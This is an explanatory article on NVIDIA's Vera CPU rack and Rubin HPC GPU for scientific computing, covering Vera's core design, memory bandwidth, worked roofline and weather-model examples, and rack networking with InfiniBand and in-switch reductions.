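# NVIDIA's Vera CPU Rack and Rubin HPC GPU for Scientific Computing

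## What NVIDIA announced and the terms needed to follow it

NVIDIA is an American company that designs processors, best known for the chips other companies use to train and run AI models. On November 16, 2026, at the annual supercomputing conference SC26 in Chicago, it made a set of announcements for a different group of customers, the scientists and engineers who run large simulations. This work is called high-performance computing (HPC), which means running large calculations, such as climate models, on many processors at once. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's founder and chief executive, had resigned four days before the announcements.

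The announcements involve two kinds of processor. A CPU (central processing unit) is a general-purpose processor with a modest number of fast, flexible cores, the parts of a chip that carry out a program's instructions. A GPU (graphics processing unit) has thousands of simple cores that do the same operation on many data items at once. An AI server usually contains both, with the CPU running the operating system and preparing the data while the GPUs do most of the arithmetic.

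### The rack, the GPU and the software

The Vera CPU rack is a liquid-cooled cabinet of 192 Vera chips, NVIDIA's current server CPUs. In its press release, NVIDIA aimed the rack at climate modeling, molecular dynamics (simulating how atoms move) and other "unaccelerated" work, meaning programs that run without GPUs. InfiniBand, a network used in many supercomputers, connects the chips. DKRZ, Germany's national climate computing center, has chosen Vera CPUs for its HLRE-5 supercomputer. Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro will sell the racks from early 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA's Vera CPU Takes Aim at x86 in Scientific Computing* (2026).

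Rubin HPC is a GPU for simulation and data processing that NVIDIA has so far only previewed. *At SC26, Nvidia debuts new Rubin HPC chip, scientific research libraries* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that it will have far more general-purpose cores than the company's current flagship GPU and will ship in 2028. Its price, power draw and memory are still unknown.

The same day, NVIDIA released Nemotron for Science, a software package containing an open AI model, a chemistry dataset and training recipes. Researchers can use it to build agents, which are AI models that work through a task in steps, running programs and acting on the results.

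The product names are easy to confuse. NVIDIA named a family of products after the astronomer Vera Rubin. "Vera Rubin" is the whole platform, which includes the CPUs, the GPUs, and the networking and software around them. NVIDIA's list of the platform's chips gives Vera as the CPU and Rubin as the GPU. Rubin HPC is a GPU within the platform, as *Nvidia Rubin HPC targets scientific simulation* (Peddie, 2026) correctly states. It is not a version of the Vera CPU, and the Vera CPU rack does not contain it. *Nvidia zapowiada Rubina dla naukowców* (Wedelek, 2026), a news item on a Polish hardware site, describes Rubin HPC as a variant of the "standard Vera Rubin", which could lead a reader to expect a new CPU as well.

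There are also two racks of Vera CPUs. The one listed on NVIDIA's website as the "Vera CPU Rack" dates from March 2026, holds up to 256 chips, and runs the many small, separate computing environments in which AI agents execute code. The SC26 rack holds fewer chips and is used for simulation. In June 2026, NVIDIA also announced another product line for science, the Vera Rubin NVL4 systems, which, unlike the two racks, contain GPUs and were due in the last quarter of the year.

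### From Grace to the SC26 rack

Vera follows Grace, NVIDIA's earlier server CPU, of which the company had shipped nearly 2.5 million by the end of May 2026. Buyers mostly got Grace as a companion to NVIDIA's GPUs, but the company also offers Vera as a general-purpose CPU, as TechSpot noted at the launch. Grace used a stock core design from Arm, a British company that licenses processor designs, while Vera uses Olympus, the first core NVIDIA has designed in-house for a data-center chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers* presented Olympus as the first core NVIDIA had created in-house, but the company had designed cores for smaller processors in the 2010s. ServeTheHome more carefully called Olympus NVIDIA's first custom core "in years".

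Both chips use the Arm instruction set. An instruction set is the list of basic commands that a processor can carry out, and a compiled program runs only on processors that use the instruction set it was compiled for. Most servers use x86, the instruction set of Intel and AMD chips, and Wang (2026), in *Hot Chips 2026*, wrote that those two companies have long dominated the market for standalone server CPUs. A laboratory that moves from x86 to Vera has to recompile its programs. Scientific users can usually do this because they tend to have the source code, but the recompiled programs may need further tuning to run at full speed. NVIDIA claimed at SC26 that tuning programs for Vera's Olympus cores can improve performance by up to 39% (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia claims Vera CPU can gain up to 39% performance boost*).

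NVIDIA introduced Vera several times. It showed the chip in January 2026 at CES, the consumer electronics fair in Las Vegas, but the emphasis there was on the Rubin GPU, according to Itdaily's *Nvidia announces Vera Rubin (again)*. It formally launched Vera on March 16 at GTC, its developer conference in San Jose. NVIDIA (2026) said then that Vera was "in full production" and that partners would sell it in the second half of the year.

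In May, Ian Buck, the NVIDIA vice president in charge of HPC, hand-delivered the first servers to the AI companies Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI and to Oracle's cloud business. NVIDIA (2026) published an account of the deliveries on May 18. At another event, held in Taiwan on May 31 (June 1 in Taipei), NVIDIA (2026) again said the chip was in full production, now with systems due in the fall. The company had already said in March that the chip was in full production, though many reports date it from the June statement. The phrase refers to manufacturing, not deliveries. The Next Web's *NVIDIA names Anthropic and OpenAI among first users of its Vera chip* noted that volume shipments to paying customers were still ahead, and that NVIDIA had not disclosed a price or how many units any of the named laboratories had committed to buy.

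On July 21, NVIDIA published a 45-page white paper on Vera's architecture, along with results on SPEC CPU 2026, an industry-standard set of test programs. On August 5, two independent chip analysts published a detailed critique of the paper, *NVIDIA’s Vera Whitepaper Has a Thread Loose* (Cozma and Lam, 2026). They admired the hardware but objected to how NVIDIA had compared it with x86. NVIDIA disclosed more technical details in late August at Hot Chips, an annual processor design conference. That same week, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, received its first Vera server.

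Until November, NVIDIA marketed Vera mainly as a processor for AI agents. But its March release also listed HPC among the chip's uses and named four supercomputing centers that planned to install it, including Los Alamos National Laboratory and the Texas Advanced Computing Center. At SC26, NVIDIA added a rack and a network arranged for simulation. The CPU was the same one customers had been receiving since May.

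### What a simulation does

A weather model divides the atmosphere into cells, boxes of air that might be ten kilometers wide and a few hundred meters tall. For each cell it stores a handful of numbers, such as temperature, pressure, humidity and wind. The model advances time in small steps. At each step it computes every cell's new values from its old values and those of its neighbors, because within a few minutes air, heat and moisture can reach a cell only from the cells next to it.

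Take temperature alone, with a steady wind from the west. A simple rule for the update is:

new temperature = old temperature − (wind speed × time step ÷ cell width) × (old temperature − western neighbor's old temperature)

If the wind blows from the west at 10 meters per second and each step lasts 300 seconds, the air moves 3 kilometers per step. In a grid of cells 10 kilometers wide, air from the western neighbor then fills 30% of each cell. If a cell is at 12 degrees and its western neighbor is at 10, the cell's new temperature is 12 − 0.3 × 2, or 11.4 degrees. The program repeats this calculation for every cell at each step, and it needs 288 steps to simulate a day. Real models track more quantities and use longer formulas, but they also update each cell from its neighbors, a pattern programmers call a stencil. Stencils are among the operations that Rubin HPC is meant to speed up, according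 to Wedelek.

Halving the width of a model's cells increases the computation about eightfold. Covering the same area takes four times as many cells, and the longest usable time step is halved because air must not cross more than one cell per step in a scheme like this one. Large models therefore run on hundreds or thousands of processors, each with its own block of the atmosphere. The network matters in a machine for simulation because, after every step, each processor sends the values along the edges of its block to the processors that hold the adjoining blocks.

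Much of a weather model suits a GPU well. The same formula applies to millions of grid cells, and no new value depends on another from the same step, so thousands of cores can work at once. The code for clouds and rain fits less well because it has many branches. It runs one calculation if a cell contains ice, another if the air is saturated, and none if the sky is clear. GPU cores work in groups that carry out the same instruction together. If only some of the cells a group is processing contain ice, the group has to go through both pieces of code, and some of its cores do nothing useful during each. Each CPU core follows its own path through the code. It is also much faster than a GPU core on a chain of dependent instructions, which helps when the work can't be split into parallel pieces.

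Many scientific programs still run only on CPUs, mainly because moving them to GPUs takes so much work. Big climate and weather codes have grown over decades, often in Fortran, and can run to hundreds of thousands of lines. To move one to GPUs, programmers have to rework its loops and manage the transfer of data between CPU and GPU memory, and scientists then have to check that the new version still gives sound results. Moving only part of a program limits the speedup. If a fifth of the original running time stays on the CPU, the program can run at most five times faster, however fast the GPU is.

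Supercomputing centers buy machines with these programs in mind. According to NVIDIA, Los Alamos plans a supercomputer, Mission, that will combine GPU nodes with 2,300 standalone Vera CPUs. John Cazes, director of HPC at the Texas center, spoke in March of bringing Vera to "our CPU users on Horizon", the center's upcoming system.

### The limit on speed

A processor can do arithmetic only on data that it has, and the data of a large simulation do not fit on the chip. They sit in separate memory chips, and the processor has to fetch them at every step. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that a processor can read from or write to memory each second. Together with the processor's peak arithmetic speed it sets a ceiling on how fast any given program can go, a rule that engineers know as the roofline model:

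attainable speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte moved)

The last quantity, which describes the program rather than the chip, is the number of arithmetic operations the program does for each byte it moves to or from memory.

In the 64-bit format that most scientific codes use, a number takes up 8 bytes. To apply the temperature rule above to one cell, the processor reads the old temperature and writes the new one, moving 16 bytes. It doesn't need to fetch the western neighbor's value, which is still on the chip from the previous cell, or the factor of 0.3, which never changes. The arithmetic is a subtraction, a multiplication and another subtraction. Three operations for 16 bytes is about 0.19 operations per byte.

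Vera's memory delivers up to 1.2 terabytes (1.2 trillion bytes) per second. Multiplying that by 0.19 gives a limit of about 225 billion operations per second. If the chip's peak arithmetic speed were, for example, 6 trillion operations per second, the temperature update would use less than 4% of it. Such a program is memory-bound, meaning that bandwidth limits its speed, because the bandwidth term is the smaller of the two. Doubling the chip's bandwidth could make the program run up to twice as fast, but doubling only its arithmetic speed would not help.

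Multiplying two large matrices, the operation that dominates AI training, is at the other extreme. For matrices of 1,200 rows and columns, it takes about 3.5 billion operations but moves only about 35 million bytes if the processor reads each matrix once and writes the result once. That is 100 operations per byte. At that ratio, the same memory could supply data for 120 trillion operations per second, twenty times the assumed peak, so arithmetic becomes the limit. A chip designed mainly for AI would therefore use its transistors differently from one designed mainly for stencils.

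Buck said at SC26 that simulations need CPUs that "can keep large datasets moving", and in March NVIDIA said Vera has twice the memory bandwidth of general-purpose CPUs. If so, the extra bandwidth could make a purely memory-bound program run up to twice as fast.

Memory-bound programs can also benefit from a GPU, because the current Rubin GPU has a memory bandwidth of up to 22 terabytes per second by Wedelek's figures, about 18 times Vera's. A stencil code already moved to GPUs will normally run better there if its data fit in the GPU's smaller memory. Vera's bandwidth matters most for programs that still run only on CPUs.

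Real programs usually run below the ceiling, often because of how their data is laid out. Processors fetch memory in blocks, typically of 64 bytes. A program uses the whole block if the values it needs are side by side, but if they are scattered, it may use only 8 of the 64 bytes, which cuts the operations per byte to an eighth. Simulations on irregular grids often have this problem because a cell's neighbors can be anywhere in memory. Peddie lists hardware for faster access to scattered data among the few features of Rubin HPC that NVIDIA has disclosed.

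## How the Vera processor works

Vera has 88 Olympus cores on one piece of silicon, a cache they all share, and eight memory modules next to the chip. NVIDIA makes only this 88-core version, and server makers can set its power limit from 250 to 450 watts. The table compares Vera with Grace, using figures from NVIDIA's June datasheet and from ServeTheHome's *Diving Deeper on NVIDIA’s Vera CPU*.

| | Grace | Vera |
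|---|---|---|
| Cores / threads | 72 / 72 | 88 / 176 |
| Level 2 cache | 1 MB per core | 2 MB per core |
| Level 3 cache (shared) | 114 MB | 164 MB |
| Vector units per core | four, 128-bit | six, 128-bit |
| Memory capacity | up to 480 GB | up to 1.5 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | up to 512 GB/s | up to 1.2 TB/s |
| Link to a GPU or second CPU | 900 GB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| Power limit | 250 W | 250–450 W |

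A one-line loop exercises most of these parts:

a[i] = b[i] + s × c[i]

The loop multiplies each number in the list c by a constant s, adds the matching number from b, and stores the result in a. It is called the triad and is the best-known part of STREAM, the standard test of memory bandwidth. A compiler might turn it into seven instructions for Vera: load two values of b, load two values of c, multiply and add, store two results, advance i, compare i with the end of the list, and jump back to the start. The instructions handle values in pairs because each of Vera's vector registers holds two 64-bit numbers.

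### Fetching and decoding

A core works in clock cycles, roughly three billion a second in a modern server chip. In each cycle, Olympus can fetch up to 16 instructions from a 64 KB instruction cache. A cache is a small, fast memory on the chip that holds copies of recently used data or instructions. Every Arm instruction is four bytes long, so the core can fetch up to 64 bytes per cycle.

The jump at the end of the loop is a branch, an instruction that can send the program to a different place. The core has to fetch the next instructions long before it finishes executing the branch, so a branch predictor predicts the outcome from what happened before. The core loses no time if the prediction is right, but otherwise it throws away the work it began on the wrong path and starts again from the branch.

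The triad's branch is easy to predict because it jumps back every time except the last. Branches in a weather model's cloud code are harder to predict, since the outcome may depend on whether a particular cell contains ice. For difficult cases, Olympus has what NVIDIA calls a neural branch predictor. NVIDIA has not explained how it works, but Tom's Hardware noted that research on the idea dates back to the late 1990s. The simplest published designs keep a list of weights for a branch, one for each of the last few dozen branch outcomes. The predictor adds a weight to a total if the corresponding branch jumped and subtracts it if not. It predicts a jump if the total is positive, then adjusts the weights once the true outcome is known. This lets it learn a link between, for example, an earlier test for freezing temperatures and a later test for ice.

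Olympus can also follow two jumps per cycle. In a loop of seven instructions, a core that followed only one jump per cycle could fetch at most seven instructions per cycle. Olympus can fetch 14, which is more than the next stage can take.

That stage is the decoder. It takes fetched instructions from a queue of up to 48 and translates them, up to ten per cycle, into the internal operations that the hardware carries out. It can also fuse some neighboring instructions into one operation, as many processors do with a comparison and the branch that depends on it.

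A decode width of ten is unusually high for a server core. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Vera CPU in Detail* gives a width of eight for AMD's Zen 5 core and six for both Intel's Redwood Cove and the Arm core in Grace. The difference in useful work is probably smaller than the difference in width between Olympus and the x86 cores, because one x86 instruction can load a value from memory and add it to another, which takes two instructions on Arm. Many x86 cores also keep recently decoded operations in a separate cache, so a short loop like the triad rarely needs their decoders after the first pass. Olympus has no such cache. Its wide decoder should help most in big programs with many branches, whose code overflows the x86 chips' cache of decoded operations. NVIDIA's white paper, much of which GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera CPU Architecture* reproduces, makes this argument for interpreters and compilers.

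### Execution

The decoded operations next enter the part of the core that can run them out of order. Each pass of the triad uses the same few registers, the named slots that hold the values a core is working on. If the core had only those slots, the second pass could not load its values of b until the first pass had finished using the same slot. Olympus therefore gives each result a fresh physical register, a step called renaming, so several passes can be in progress at once. An operation starts as soon as its inputs are ready. A list called the reorder buffer records the original sequence, so the program's results come out as if everything had run in order.

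The size of the reorder buffer limits how many instructions the core can process while it waits for data. Fetching data from main memory takes on the order of 100 nanoseconds, or 300 cycles at 3 GHz. A ten-wide core could decode up to 3,000 instructions in that time, but the reorder buffers of comparable cores hold several hundred. NVIDIA has not disclosed how many Olympus's buffer holds.

Two other techniques shorten chains of operations that depend on one another. With value prediction, the core supplies an expected result before the real one is available, lets later operations use it, and checks it afterward. With memory renaming, a value that the program stores and soon loads again can go directly to the operation that needs it. Neither speeds up the triad much, because no element depends on another.

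Olympus has 18 execution pipes, by ServeTheHome's count, and each can start one operation per cycle. Eight handle integers, six handle vectors and floating-point numbers, and four handle loads and stores. NVIDIA's *Olympus CPU Core Software Optimization Guide* (2025) also shows eight integer pipes, two of which can multiply and divide. Some accounts list eight simple integer units and two complex ones, which counts those two pipes twice.

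The six vector pipes in each core do most of the arithmetic in a scientific program. A vector instruction applies one operation to several numbers at once, and the triad's multiply-add performs two operations on each of two numbers. The six pipes can therefore do 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 operations per cycle. At an assumed clock speed of 3 gigahertz, 88 cores can do about 6.3 trillion operations per second.

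According to NVIDIA's guide, a multiply-add takes four cycles to finish, but each pipe can start a new one every cycle. Keeping all six pipes busy therefore requires 24 independent multiply-adds in progress. The triad can easily supply these, but in a running total each addition needs the previous result. The guide gives a minimum of two cycles between such additions, so a single running total uses at most a twelfth of the core's multiply-add capacity. Programmers and compilers avoid this limit by keeping several partial totals and adding them at the end.

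AMD's and Intel's current server cores can use 512-bit vectors, which hold eight 64-bit numbers, while Vera's hold two. The AMD and Intel cores have fewer vector units, but each unit does far more work per instruction. *NVIDIA Vera* (Moore, Green and McIntosh-Smith, 2026), the first independent study of the chip's internal design for scientific computing, lists the narrow vectors as one of the chip's two main weaknesses. The other is that many scientific programs have been tuned less for Arm than for x86.

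### Caches and prefetching

To load data, a core first checks its 96 KB level 1 data cache. If the data are there, a vector load takes six cycles. If not, the core checks its own 2 MB level 2 cache, then the 164 MB level 3 cache that all cores share, and finally main memory. Each level holds more data than the one before it and takes longer to access.

The level 3 cache holds about 20 million 64-bit numbers. A weather model that stores five numbers per cell could fit about four million cells in it, but would have to read a larger grid from main memory at every time step. The biggest AMD and Intel chips have considerably more level 3 cache than Vera. NVIDIA put more of Vera's space into the private level 2 caches, which total 176 MB.

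Prefetchers fetch data into the caches before the program requests it. This is simple for the triad, because the addresses increase by a fixed amount. Irregular grids are much harder. Programs that use them usually keep a list of each cell's neighbors and read values such as `temperature[neighbor[j]]`. The core can't compute the temperature's address until the neighbor list entry arrives, so it waits for two memory accesses in a row.

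Olympus has five kinds of prefetcher. One, which NVIDIA calls a graph prefetcher, detects when the values in one array serve as positions in another. It then reads the first array ahead of the program and fetches the matching entries of the second. To ServeTheHome's knowledge, neither AMD nor Intel has a similar prefetcher. Another, the correlated-miss prefetcher, records a series of addresses that were missing from the cache and fetches the same series when it starts to repeat. Moore and colleagues expect it to help programs that sweep over the same irregular grid many times, provided the data fit in the caches.

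A prefetcher reduces waiting but not traffic, so a program that uses only a small part of each memory block still wastes bandwidth.

### Two threads on one core

A thread is a sequence of instructions with its own set of registers. Each Olympus core can hold two threads, so the 88 cores appear to the operating system as 176 processors. The second thread can use capacity that the first leaves idle, for example by computing while the first waits for memory.

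Most x86 server chips also offer two threads per core. In Intel's version, Hyper-Threading, the core splits some of its buffers between the threads, but the threads share the execution units. Operations from both can start in the same cycle, and either thread can use whatever units the other leaves free. Some descriptions of Vera call this time-slicing, which is inaccurate because the threads don't take turns.

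NVIDIA's spatial multithreading divides nearly everything in the core, except the caches, between threads. A thread running alone can send ten operations per cycle to the execution stage. According to NVIDIA's guide, that limit falls to five per thread when two threads are active, and the limit for loads and stores falls from eight to four. Each thread also gets about half the throughput of most execution pipes.

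As a simplified example, suppose that one thread could use eight operations per cycle and the other only two. A core that shared its ten slots freely could run both at full speed, but one that gives each thread five slots can complete only seven operations per cycle, because the first thread can't use the three slots that the second leaves empty.

In return, neither thread can take over the other's units. On a core with shared units, a program's speed can change depending on what the other thread is doing. This matters to a cloud provider that sells single threads to different customers. It can also matter in a simulation that exchanges data after every time step, since all the processors have to wait for the slowest one. The two threads still compete for cache space and memory bandwidth, though, so one can slow the other.

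When the second thread is idle, the core gives all its resources to the first. NVIDIA describes this as a way to run a demanding program at full speed while the second thread handles background work such as timers, logging and network traffic. But Moore and colleagues report that the core splits nearly all its pipeline resources in half whenever the second thread is active, so even a small background task slows a program that needs the full width of the core. They mention one exception, a setting that splits the vector units only when both threads are running vector instructions.

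A second thread per core helps little in a loop like the triad, because 88 threads can already saturate the memory bandwidth. It helps more when each thread spends much of its time waiting for scattered data or works through a long chain of dependent operations.

### One die for all the cores

Large server CPUs usually consist of several dies, or pieces of silicon, joined in one package. AMD spreads its cores over as many as 16 dies and Intel uses up to three, while Vera has all its cores on one. NVIDIA calls this design "monolithic", but the term covers only the cores, their caches and the fabric between them. NVIDIA said at Hot Chips that the whole design was too big for a single die, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera CPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The package contains six dies, and the memory controllers and the input and output circuits are on separate dies from the cores.

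The fabric is the on-chip network that links the cores to one another, to the level 3 cache and to memory. It has four main switches, each at the center of a quarter of the die. Each switch serves two groups of 11 cores, two 20.5 MB blocks of level 3 cache and one path to memory, for a total of 88 cores and 164 MB of cache. The fabric also keeps the caches coherent, so that when one core changes a value held in another core's cache, the second core does not keep using the old copy.

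NVIDIA gives the fabric's bandwidth as 3.4 terabytes per second, about 2.8 times that of main memory. The fabric needs more bandwidth than memory because it carries traffic between cores and to and from the level 3 cache, in addition to all data from memory. According to ServeTheHome, NVIDIA says this bandwidth is enough for the chip to work as one large CPU even though it is divided into quarters.

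On a CPU with several core dies, the time to reach another core or a piece of memory can depend heavily on its location. In the Bristol tests, two cores on the same AMD die exchanged data in about 27 nanoseconds, but two on different dies needed at least 130. The slowest pair on Vera took 77. But a single die can't be larger than the area that chipmaking equipment can expose at once, and a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. AMD can add more dies instead, and its chips reach well over 100 cores.

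In a non-uniform memory access (NUMA) system, each core is closer to some memory than to the rest. A NUMA domain is a group of cores and the memory nearest to them. Programmers have to account for these domains because operating systems usually place data near the core that first writes it.

On a chip with three domains, like the Intel processor in the Bristol study, a program that fills its arrays using one core may put all the data in one domain. When the program then computes on all the cores, each one has to fetch data through the same third of the chip's memory channels, and a memory-bound program could run at a third of its possible speed. The usual remedy is to have each core fill the part of the array it will use later, and to stop the operating system from moving threads between domains. This can take a lot of work in a large, old simulation code.

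A Vera chip is a single domain, so its programmers can skip these steps. Moore and colleagues found that it reached its full bandwidth regardless of which cores they used, while the AMD and Intel chips needed careful placement. NVIDIA contrasts Vera's design with x86 servers that have as many as 32 domains across two processors, but that is an extreme case, and the number depends partly on configuration. The AMD chip in the Bristol study was also configured to appear to software as one domain, which simplifies programming but doesn't shorten the distances.

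Data from the network have farther to travel to some Vera cores than to others, because two of the fabric's four switches connect directly to the input and output die and the other two connect to NVLink-C2C, the link to a GPU or a second Vera. A server with two Veras also has two domains. The link between them carries up to 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, less than the 1.2 terabytes per second of each chip's own memory, so programs that use both processors still benefit from careful placement.

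### Memory modules

Vera uses LPDDR5X, a low-power memory developed for phones and thin laptops. Manufacturers normally solder it to the circuit board because it needs very short connections to run at full speed. SOCAMM2 (Small Outline Compression Attached Memory Module) puts the same memory on small removable modules that sit close to the processor.

Each of Vera's eight modules has a 128-bit connection, for a total of 1,024 bits, or 128 bytes. The memory makes up to 9.6 billion transfers per second, so the peak bandwidth is:

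9.6 billion × 128 bytes = 1,228.8 gigabytes per second

NVIDIA rounds Vera's peak memory bandwidth to 1.2 terabytes per second. The AMD server that NVIDIA used in its own tests had 12 modules of DDR5, the standard server memory, for each processor. Each module transfers 8 bytes at a time, 6.4 billion times per second, so the 12 together peak at 614 gigabytes per second. Vera has twice that because its memory connection is a third wider and runs at one and a half times the speed.

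Low power is the other main attraction. By NVIDIA's figures, a full set of Vera's memory modules uses 30 to 40 watts, whereas the memory of a large DDR5 server can use well over 100. NVIDIA's datasheet lists roughly twice the bandwidth of x86 at half the memory power, which would be four times the bandwidth per watt, but the company claims five times on its product page.

DDR5 servers can hold more memory per processor than Vera, which takes between 256 GB and 1.5 TB, or 32 to 192 GB per module. A DDR5 server with 12 slots per processor holds 1.5 TB with 128 GB modules and 3 TB with 256 GB modules, and some servers have 24 slots. Vera can use more memory through CXL, a standard for attaching memory over the same kind of connection as network cards, but this memory is slower than the chip's own. A large database might need more than 1.5 TB per processor, but few simulations do, because they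 split their grids over many machines.

Grace's memory was soldered in place, but on Vera, as with DDR5, a technician can replace a failed module without discarding the processor or its board. The chip can also stop using damaged areas of memory and redirect traffic away from a faulty channel. DDR5 still has the larger market, with many more suppliers and module sizes.

On data sets above 512 MB, Vera had the highest memory latency for a single request of the four chips that Moore and colleagues tested. NVIDIA's claim of up to 40% lower latency than x86 applies to memory under heavy load, when requests queue. These can both be true because more bandwidth shortens the queue without making an individual access faster.

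### What the bandwidth allows

For each element of the triad, the processor reads 8 bytes from b and 8 from c and writes 8 to a. That is 24 bytes for two operations, a multiplication and an addition. If the lists are too long for the caches, the limit is:

1.2 trillion bytes per second ÷ 24 bytes × 2 operations = 100 billion operations per second

This is less than 2% of the 6.3 trillion operations per second the vector units could do at 3 gigahertz. The triad is therefore memory-bound, like the temperature update, and faster cores would not help. Caches also often load a block from memory before a core overwrites part of it. That would add another 8 bytes per element and reduce the maximum to 75 billion operations per second. Many processors skip this load when they detect that a program is overwriting whole blocks.

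The triad loop can reach full speed without all 88 cores. One core can draw up to 80 gigabytes per second when the others leave bandwidth free, according to TechSpot. At that rate, 15 cores would use all 1.2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and the other 73 would not make the loop faster.

With every core active, an equal share of the memory bandwidth is about 13.6 gigabytes per second per core. NVIDIA's materials also give 14, which comes from the unrounded peak, and 12.7, which is close to what the memory delivers in practice. The table uses the triad bandwidth that Moore and colleagues measured, divided by the number of cores.

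| Chip | Cores | Measured bandwidth (GB/s) | Per core (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Vera | 88 | 1,088 | 12.4 |
| NVIDIA Grace | 72 | 449 | 6.2 |
| Intel Xeon 6975P-C | 96 | 553 | 5.8 |
| AMD EPYC 9R45 | 96 | 332 | 3.5 |

A Vera core had about twice the bandwidth of an Intel core and more than three times that of an AMD core. The AMD and Intel chips were versions made for Amazon's cloud. The AMD result may understate what its design can do, since it is just over half the 614 gigabytes per second that 12 fast DDR5 modules can provide.

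NVIDIA claims a larger gap in its white paper, with 12.7 gigabytes per second per core for Vera and 3.1 for a competing x86 chip. The ratio depends heavily on the choice of competitor. The same 614 gigabytes per second comes to 4.8 per core on a 128-core chip and 9.6 on a 64-core chip, although both could run the triad equally fast. Total bandwidth is the better guide for a memory-bound program that can use the whole processor. Bandwidth per core is more useful for judging whether a chip has more cores than its memory can supply.

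## How 192 Vera processors are joined in one rack

The rack is built from trays, flat metal drawers that slide into the cabinet. Each tray is one rack unit (1U, or 4.45 centimeters) high and holds eight Vera CPUs with their memory, plus flash storage and management electronics. The 192 CPUs therefore take up 24 trays.

At their highest power setting, eight Veras give off 3.6 kilowatts of heat in a space less than five centimeters high. It would be hard for fans to push enough air through it, so liquid carries the heat away. The rack's CPUs alone can draw 48 to 86 kilowatts, depending on the power limit.

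NVIDIA reused the chassis, power distribution and cooling of its NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, and says this makes the new rack easier to install and service. Manufacturers already make these parts, and a data center with NVL72 racks has much of the power supply and plumbing the new rack would need.

The table multiplies the figures for one chip by 192 and compares the results with NVIDIA's totals.

| | One Vera | 192 Veras | NVIDIA's figure for the rack |
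|---|---|---|---|
| Cores | 88 | 16,896 | – |
| Threads | 176 | 33,792 | – |
| Memory | 1.536 TB | 295 TB | about 300 TB |
| Peak memory bandwidth | 1.2 TB/s | 230 TB/s | more than 200 TB/s |

NVIDIA's total of 300 TB of memory works out to 1.56 TB per CPU. This is slightly more than a Vera can hold, because the total is rounded, but it implies that every chip has the maximum amount of memory. The rack also has 1,000 TB of storage, or about 42 TB per tray.

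NVIDIA's bandwidth figure is low for a theoretical peak and close to what programs might get in practice. Moore and colleagues measured 1,088 gigabytes per second on one chip, which would total 209 terabytes per second across 192 chips. NVIDIA's March rack for AI agents is denser, with 22,528 cores, according to heise online's *Nvidia attacks AMD and Intel with ARM server processor Vera*.

The rack's 300 TB of memory is spread over many separate servers, so a core can't directly load a number from the memory of a server in another tray. The program has to send the number over the network as a message. Most large simulations do this with MPI (Message Passing Interface), a standard set of functions for exchanging data between processors.

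### The network between the processors

An InfiniBand network consists of adapters, which connect servers to the network, and switches, which pass messages from one cable to another. An adapter can read data directly from its own server's memory and have the adapter at the other end write it directly into the destination's memory. The transfer bypasses the operating systems at both ends, which saves time on every message.

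The rack uses Quantum-X800, NVIDIA's current generation of InfiniBand. Each port carries 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second in each direction, a twelfth of the bandwidth between a Vera and its own memory. A short message between two servers typically takes one to two microseconds (millionths of a second), while a core waits about a tenth of a microsecond for its own memory. A simulation therefore runs well on many processors only if each one can do a lot of work on its own data for every byte it exchanges with the others.

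### One time step across the rack

A global weather model might use cells 5 kilometers wide. The Earth's surface covers about 510 million square kilometers, so the model would have some 20 million columns of air and, with 90 layers, 1.8 billion cells. Each of the 192 CPUs would get a block of about 106,000 columns, roughly 326 on a side, containing 9.6 million cells. As in the earlier weather example, the model would store five numbers per cell, at 8 bytes each.

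Each CPU first computes the new values for its own block. Reading five old numbers and writing five new ones moves 80 bytes per cell, or 765 megabytes for the block. At the bandwidth measured on Vera, this takes about 700 microseconds. A real model stores many more quantities and goes through them several times per step, so its steps take longer.

The CPUs then exchange boundary values. Each CPU keeps copies of the cells just outside its block, called a halo, and updates them with values from the four adjoining CPUs. Each side of the block has 326 × 90 cells, or 1.2 megabytes of data, and all four sides total 4.7 megabytes. If each CPU has an 800-gigabit port to itself, the exchange takes 47 microseconds.

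Finally, the model may require a number that depends on the whole globe, such as the total mass of air, which shows whether any has gone missing. Each CPU adds up its own cells, and the network combines the 192 subtotals. Each subtotal is only 8 bytes, so bandwidth hardly matters. Most of the time is spent waiting for messages, because the total isn't complete until the last subtotal arrives. At 1.5 microseconds per message, a sum in eight rounds takes 12 microseconds.

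Processors may have to wait at each of these points. A CPU can't update the cells at the edge of its block until its neighbors' values arrive, but it can work on the interior while it waits. Only about 1% of the columns in this example are at an edge, so a well-written program can overlap nearly all of the exchange with computation. The global sum is harder to overlap if the program needs the result before it can continue.

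Uneven work can add more delay than either. Suppose one block contains many storms and takes 800 microseconds to compute, while the others take 700. The other 191 CPUs then wait 100 microseconds at the global sum, about eight times as long as the sum itself takes. A faster network would not shorten this wait, so programmers give smaller blocks to the CPUs whose regions need more work.

A program also spends a larger share of its time waiting as it spreads over more processors. The next table gives the times in microseconds for the same model on one rack and on two, assuming that the work is divided evenly among the processors and that the program does not overlap communication with computation.

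| | One rack (192 CPUs) | Two racks (384 CPUs) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 700 | 350 |
| Boundary exchange | 47 | 33 |
| Global sum | 12 | 14 |
| Whole step | 759 | 397 |

With twice as many CPUs, each block has half the area, but its sides are only about 30% shorter. The boundary exchange therefore shrinks less than the computing, and the global sum takes slightly longer because it needs another round. The second rack makes the model 1.9 times as fast, and each further doubling would gain less.

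### Adding numbers inside the switches

The processors can compute a global sum among themselves by pairing up. In the first round, each one swaps subtotals with a partner and adds the two, so both hold the sum for two processors. In the second round, each swaps with a processor from another pair, and they all hold sums for four. The number of subtotals included can at most double in each round:

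rounds needed = log₂(number of processors), rounded up

For 192 processors, log₂ is about 7.6, so the sum takes at least eight rounds. A common version of the method takes nine, because 192 is not a power of two. First, 64 processors send their subtotals to partners among the other 128. Those 128 then do seven rounds of swaps, and the partners send the result back to the 64.

SHARP (Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol) moves the additions into the network. The switches have circuits that do arithmetic on the data passing through them. Each CPU sends its subtotal once, to the switch it is attached to. That switch adds the subtotals from all its CPUs and sends the sum to a switch one level higher. The top switch adds the sums it receives and sends the total back down, and the switches below copy it to every CPU.

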